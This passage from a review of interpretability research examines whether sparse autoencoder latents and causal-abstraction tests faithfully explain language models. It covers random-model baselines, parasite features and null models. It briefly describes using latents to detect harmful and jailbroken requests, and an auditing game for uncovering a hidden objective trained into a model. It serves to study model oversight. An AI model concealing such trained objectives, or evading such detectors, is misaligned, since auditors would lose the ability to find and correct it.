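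Agreement between seeds would not be enough anyway. The loss rewards absorption, so SAEs with different seeds can all learn the same misleading latent.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Labels for latents can also score well when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, then tested each label by using it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the latent.

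In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. A control experiment gave each occurrence of a token its own random input vector. Labels then scored close to chance, so the method can at least detect a complete lack of structure.

Text has a lot of structure before any model processes it, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, in late layers as well as early ones. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The SAEs captured this difference between the networks, but the label scores did not reflect it. A high score is not evidence of learned computation, since an SAE might be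 correctly describing a random network that keeps different words apart.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, but fixed either the encoder weights or the decoder directions at random values. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The best of these baselines came close to ordinary SAEs:

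| Test | Best baselines | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still gain a learned component up to 0.6 times its own length. That is large compared with the cosine similarity between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, which is typically about 0.02.

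The strictly frozen versions are cleaner controls, and they did clearly worse on two of the tests, reproducing only 58–60% of the variance and scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing facts. But an SAE with fixed random directions recognised concepts from a single latent with 70% accuracy, which matched the ordinary SAE at the same sparsity. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often track a given concept by chance, so the concept test is poor evidence of a meaningful dictionary. Reconstruction and editing do partly reflect what the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

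### Small changes in wording

A safety auditor who relies on SAE latents would want them to change little when someone rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested for this stability in five families of open models: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a distilled version of Qwen. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym from a lexical database and compared the 20 most active latents before and after.

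The overlap score is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Its average over layers ranged from 0.37 in GPT-2 to 0.78 in Gemma 2, or roughly 11 and 18 shared latents out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. In one example, the leading latents for a request about growing a pathogen changed to ones about workplace culture.

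An accurate SAE should show some of this change, because a synonym from a database doesn't always fit the context. In the GPT-2 experiments, the model itself changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the one-word swaps. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the SAEs misdescribed the models, but it is a good reason not to approve a request based only on its top latents.

Ladner and Althoff also retrained a GPT-2 SAE to handle worst-case changes to its inputs. This cut their upper bound on the reconstruction error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 latents were guaranteed to stay in place, which they attribute to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

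### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's dictionary with. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach and tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, because it would ignore accidental patterns in its training data.

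They trained both kinds of classifier on activations from a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests, some with jailbreaks added, and harmless instructions. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks, as well as harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as listing synonyms for its key words.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) No single latent fitted even the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted it but did worse than the linear probe on new prompts, although combining five or more latents closed most of the gap. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the difference but did not remove it. A linear probe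 trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost 0.002 AUROC on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones, so the reconstruction error contained some of the relevant information.

The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, citing this result and similar failures elsewhere. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce a classifier that generalises better than a linear probe. The team had become unsure about this too, and it allows that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature. One member replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The negative result is strong evidence against using these SAEs as detectors, but weaker evidence about whether their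 latents are real features.

The team also saw progress in newer designs, especially Matryoshka SAEs. These train several nested dictionaries at once, and each must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. A small dictionary has no room for a "short" latent, so its "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short" as well. This makes absorption less likely, but it does not guarantee that the SAE finds the right features. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that missed most of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

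### SAEs as a source of hypotheses

SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions, and they corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

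For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the latent was one of the model's own units, because it gave the researchers a hypothesis they could confirm by reading the prompts. Marks is likewise content to treat SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.

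Other methods can rival SAEs even as a source of hypotheses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at revealing accidental patterns and poor-quality data. In an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, investigators tried to discover an objective that another team had deliberately trained into a model. SAEs initially looked valuable, but searching the training data by meaning proved to be a good alternative.

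Marks sees more promise in cases where researchers know what is wrong but lack the data to correct it. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies also relied on their gender. Marks and colleagues identified the latents that seemed to represent gender and removed their influence, without labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but expects interpretability to matter more where no such simple fix exists. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since people willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could instead collect the missing data.

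## Does passing a causal-abstraction test prove an explanation faithful?

A sparse autoencoder can suggest what a model represents. To learn how the model reaches its answer, researchers also need a hypothesis about the steps and a way to test it. One such test comes from causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search (DAS) and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

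### A small example

Suppose a network sees four symbols and has to decide whether the first pair is related in the same way as the second. The answer is yes for AABB, because both pairs match, and for ABCD, because neither does. It is no for AABC. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher takes four steps:

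1. She chooses an inner variable of the algorithm, such as "the first pair matches".
2. She chooses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the network's activation as a new list of numbers, and decides which of these numbers stand for the variable.
3. She runs both systems on two inputs, A and B, and intervenes on the run for B. In the algorithm, she gives the variable its value from A. In the network, she applies φ to both activations, copies the chosen numbers from A to B, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish.
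4. She compares the two outputs. IIA is the share of input pairs for which they agree.

If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs and every inner variable, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under φ.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network for this task. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, its first layer computes x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, and sets negative results to zero. The first two numbers are equal only if the first pair matches, so φ can leave the activation as it is. Suppose input B is 1, 0, 1, 1, which gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer no, and input A is 1, 1, 0, 1, which gives (0, 0, 0, 1). In the algorithm, setting "the first pair matches" to its value from A changes the answer for B to yes. In the network, copying the first two numbers from A into the activation for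 B gives (0, 0, 0, 0), and the answer also becomes yes.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same task and found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They found the variables after rotating the activation space, using the kind of linear map that DAS normally learns.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Nothing in the definition requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

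- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as finite strings of text do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

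The proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can encode whatever the algorithm would compute from that input. Copying numbers from one input's encoding into another's usually produces a combination that no real input has, so φ⁻¹ can send that combination to an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

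Their experiments show that researchers often can. They used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps, trained them by gradient descent, and measured IIA on held-out examples. On the pair-matching task, non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer of a small network, while linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. The linear results alone might suggest that the network no longer stored the variables in a usable form in the third layer. Non-linear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% when the network was untrained.

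The team then tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the GPT-2 experiments. Their algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size tested. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model has no mechanism for picking out the right name, so the map must be supplying much of the computation.

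The exception was an algorithm that copies the first symbol and does everything else in a single later step. Its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The team suspects their reversible networks were too small for it.

### How complex may a map be?

These results leave researchers with a dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues found such variables in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no example in a pretrained large language model. If researchers allow more complex maps, a high IIA may reflect the map's abilities rather than the network's, and they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In a similar debate about probes, researchers proposed several ways to penalise or control for complexity but did not agree on a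 solution.

Results from the 410M Pythia model seem to favour linear maps. The model starts to learn the name task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues see the appeal of concluding that the linear maps were tracking the real mechanism, but they could not justify that conclusion formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

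### Judging maps by what they predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map allows precise control of the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that this does not make the algorithm a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they have not tried, or after further training.

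They give the example of a child who solves the pair-matching task with shapes and faces. If she does this by comparing the two relations, she should also be able to do it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A map that works like a lookup table doesn't support this prediction, because it has no entry for arrows. On this view, researchers should choose the class of maps that best predicts new behaviour, and the right class may vary between systems and tasks.

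Geiger and colleagues also stress that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn. This was true for the copying algorithm, but reversible networks matched the other algorithms almost perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that causal variables help with prediction. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after a task's format changed. They first used DAS, with linear maps, to find where the model stores a key variable on familiar inputs. For each new input, they copied this variable into several inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the answers changed as the algorithm predicted, the model had probably processed the new input in its usual way, so they predicted a correct answer.

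In one task, the model judges whether a price lies within a given range. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered its accuracy from 96% to 91%. The patching method predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.86. The best method that used the model's confidence or a probe chosen without causal analysis scored 0.63. Across five tasks, each with two kinds of change, patching did best in eight of the ten cases. However, its high score on the price task depended on extracting the final answer from the model's text. A simpler version that used the probabilities of the first few output tokens scored only 0.62.

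Representations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, except when IIA was close to 1. Some representations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, perhaps because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using prediction to choose between representations with similar IIA. This supports using prediction as a test and means that IIA cannot replace it.

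Passing a routine held-out test is not enough either. The non-linear maps that aligned algorithms with untrained models passed one, but failed when Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in ways that a memorised map could not handle.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps does not solve the problem with flexible ones. A parasite feature combines two directions that are unrelated in the model's computation: a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output when an intervention moves the activation along it.

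Their main example is deliberately absurd. A language model needs to know whether a subject is masculine or feminine to choose "he" or "she", and whether it is singular or plural to choose "is" or "are". A map could link gender to number, so that patching in a feminine subject makes the verb plural. The model would then appear to use gender to choose the verb.

A linear map can do this because it can read from one direction and write to another. When a researcher patches one number from A into B, the new activation is

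act_B + [r · (act_A − act_B)]w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. Let d be the gender direction and s the number direction, perpendicular and both of length 1. Suppose masculine subjects lie at −1 along d and feminine ones at +1. All the subjects are singular and lie at −1 along s, and the model chooses a plural verb above 0. Now take r = d and w = d + s. Patching from a feminine prompt into a masculine one adds 2 along both directions, so the position along s goes from −1 to +1 and the verb becomes plural. Patching between two masculine prompts changes nothing, as the false hypothesis predicts.

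Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. The inputs must form two clear clusters along the discriminative direction, and moving along the steering direction must reliably change the output. The clusters must also be tight enough that a patch within one cluster does not accidentally change the output.

A rotation is less likely to pass the test misleadingly, but it still can. It has to read and write along the same direction, and it cannot amplify the difference between inputs. In the example, patching along (d + s)/√2 moves the activation by only 1 along s, which takes it to the boundary but not past it. If the gap between masculine and feminine subjects were wide enough, a rotation would succeed too, and the paper proves a version of the theorem for this case.

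The team's experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each one rotates the whole activation and then applies a further linear map to just two of the resulting numbers. In Pythia-1b, such maps could make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, and they did this more effectively than rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation worked about as well as the best of the more flexible maps, and each changed the odds between singular and plural verbs roughly twelvefold. The team does not know why, but ordinary DAS may find parasites there as well.

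### The carried one

Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender, but the team's other main example is a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Researchers had proposed, in a benchmark for interpretability methods, that Llama 3.1 8B might use a similar "carry" variable. If it does, patching in the variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

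Several checks suggest that the successful map had found a parasite. In one, the team removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used and let the model continue. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The model hardly seems to need this subspace for addition, but the result is not conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

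In a more telling check, the team tested hypotheses that are certainly false. They trained maps to make the carry variable change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. Since maps could also make the variable add these wrong amounts, success in adding 10 is little evidence that the model carries. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps encoded non-linearly, but this test did not find one.

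The team also plotted how the output changed as they moved prompts around the two-dimensional subspace. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones, so the direction that separated the prompts could also be the one that changed the output. For the parasites, the two directions were perpendicular. The prompts formed two groups, but both lay in a region where the output did not change.

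This diagnostic is helpful, but it does not define faithfulness. The argument depends on the two directions being causally unrelated, and the authors admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define in a deep network. It is easy to judge whether gender and verb number are causally unrelated, but much harder to judge this for two aspects of arithmetic.

Parasite features resemble the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, but Wu and colleagues' defence of null-space components does not cover them, because a parasite need not involve a null space. The model may use the gender direction for pronouns, and the number direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The problem is that only the map connects the two. A patched activation may also look quite natural, because it can fall where the model's activations fall on other inputs.

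Parasites can pass some tests of generalisation. In another experiment, the team made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama described its sentiment as positive or negative. None of the nouns and adjectives in the test reviews had appeared in training, yet patching across topics still made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label. This parasite was imperfect, because patches within a topic also shifted the answer when they should have had no effect, but testing on new vocabulary alone did not expose it.

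### More than one explanation can pass

Even without a learned map, the test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true but not both, while another looks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

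The networks were small enough for the team to search every group of neurons. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tested two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with an IIA of 1. Each algorithm also fitted in several places in the network. The team then worked in the opposite order, looking first for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found many, and each allowed several interpretations.

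Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, because the evidence does not determine a single answer. Perfect agreement is easier to reach with so few possible inputs, so the number of rival explanations may not be the same for language models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally that exact agreement under interventions does not settle where a network represents each variable, and this logical point applies to language models too.

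Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, and that explanations can be compatible if they describe different behaviours or levels of detail. But the rival explanations in their paper concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail, so determining which algorithm the network runs requires further evidence.

### Dead salmon and null models

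Some of the same researchers propose a broader standard in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain responses to the photographs because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The interpretability equivalent is getting an explanation from a complete analysis of a network that cannot contain the mechanism. Examples include the perfect alignments with untrained Pythia models and the readable sparse autoencoder latents from random transformers.

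The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate from limited data and test it against alternatives. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), for example, depends on a sample of input pairs and often on a search with random elements, yet papers typically report it as a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

The simplest alternative, or null model, is the same network with random weights. If the method scores as well on 20 random versions as on the trained network, the score detects no effect of training. If it scores higher on the trained network than on all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Other null models are narrower. Randomising one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained checkpoint can show whether the result appears before the ability it is supposed to explain.

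*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls a comparison with random weights a low bar. That comparison would catch many of the non-linear maps, but a parasite might pass it, because training can create the directions that the parasite combines. For the carry variable, the useful control was to test a false algorithm on the same trained model.

Null models do not remove non-identifiability either, since two incompatible explanations can both beat every random network. The paper recommends reporting every surviving explanation and looking for interventions on which they disagree. Researchers who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm can keep that view, according to the paper, but they need evidence that singles that algorithm out.
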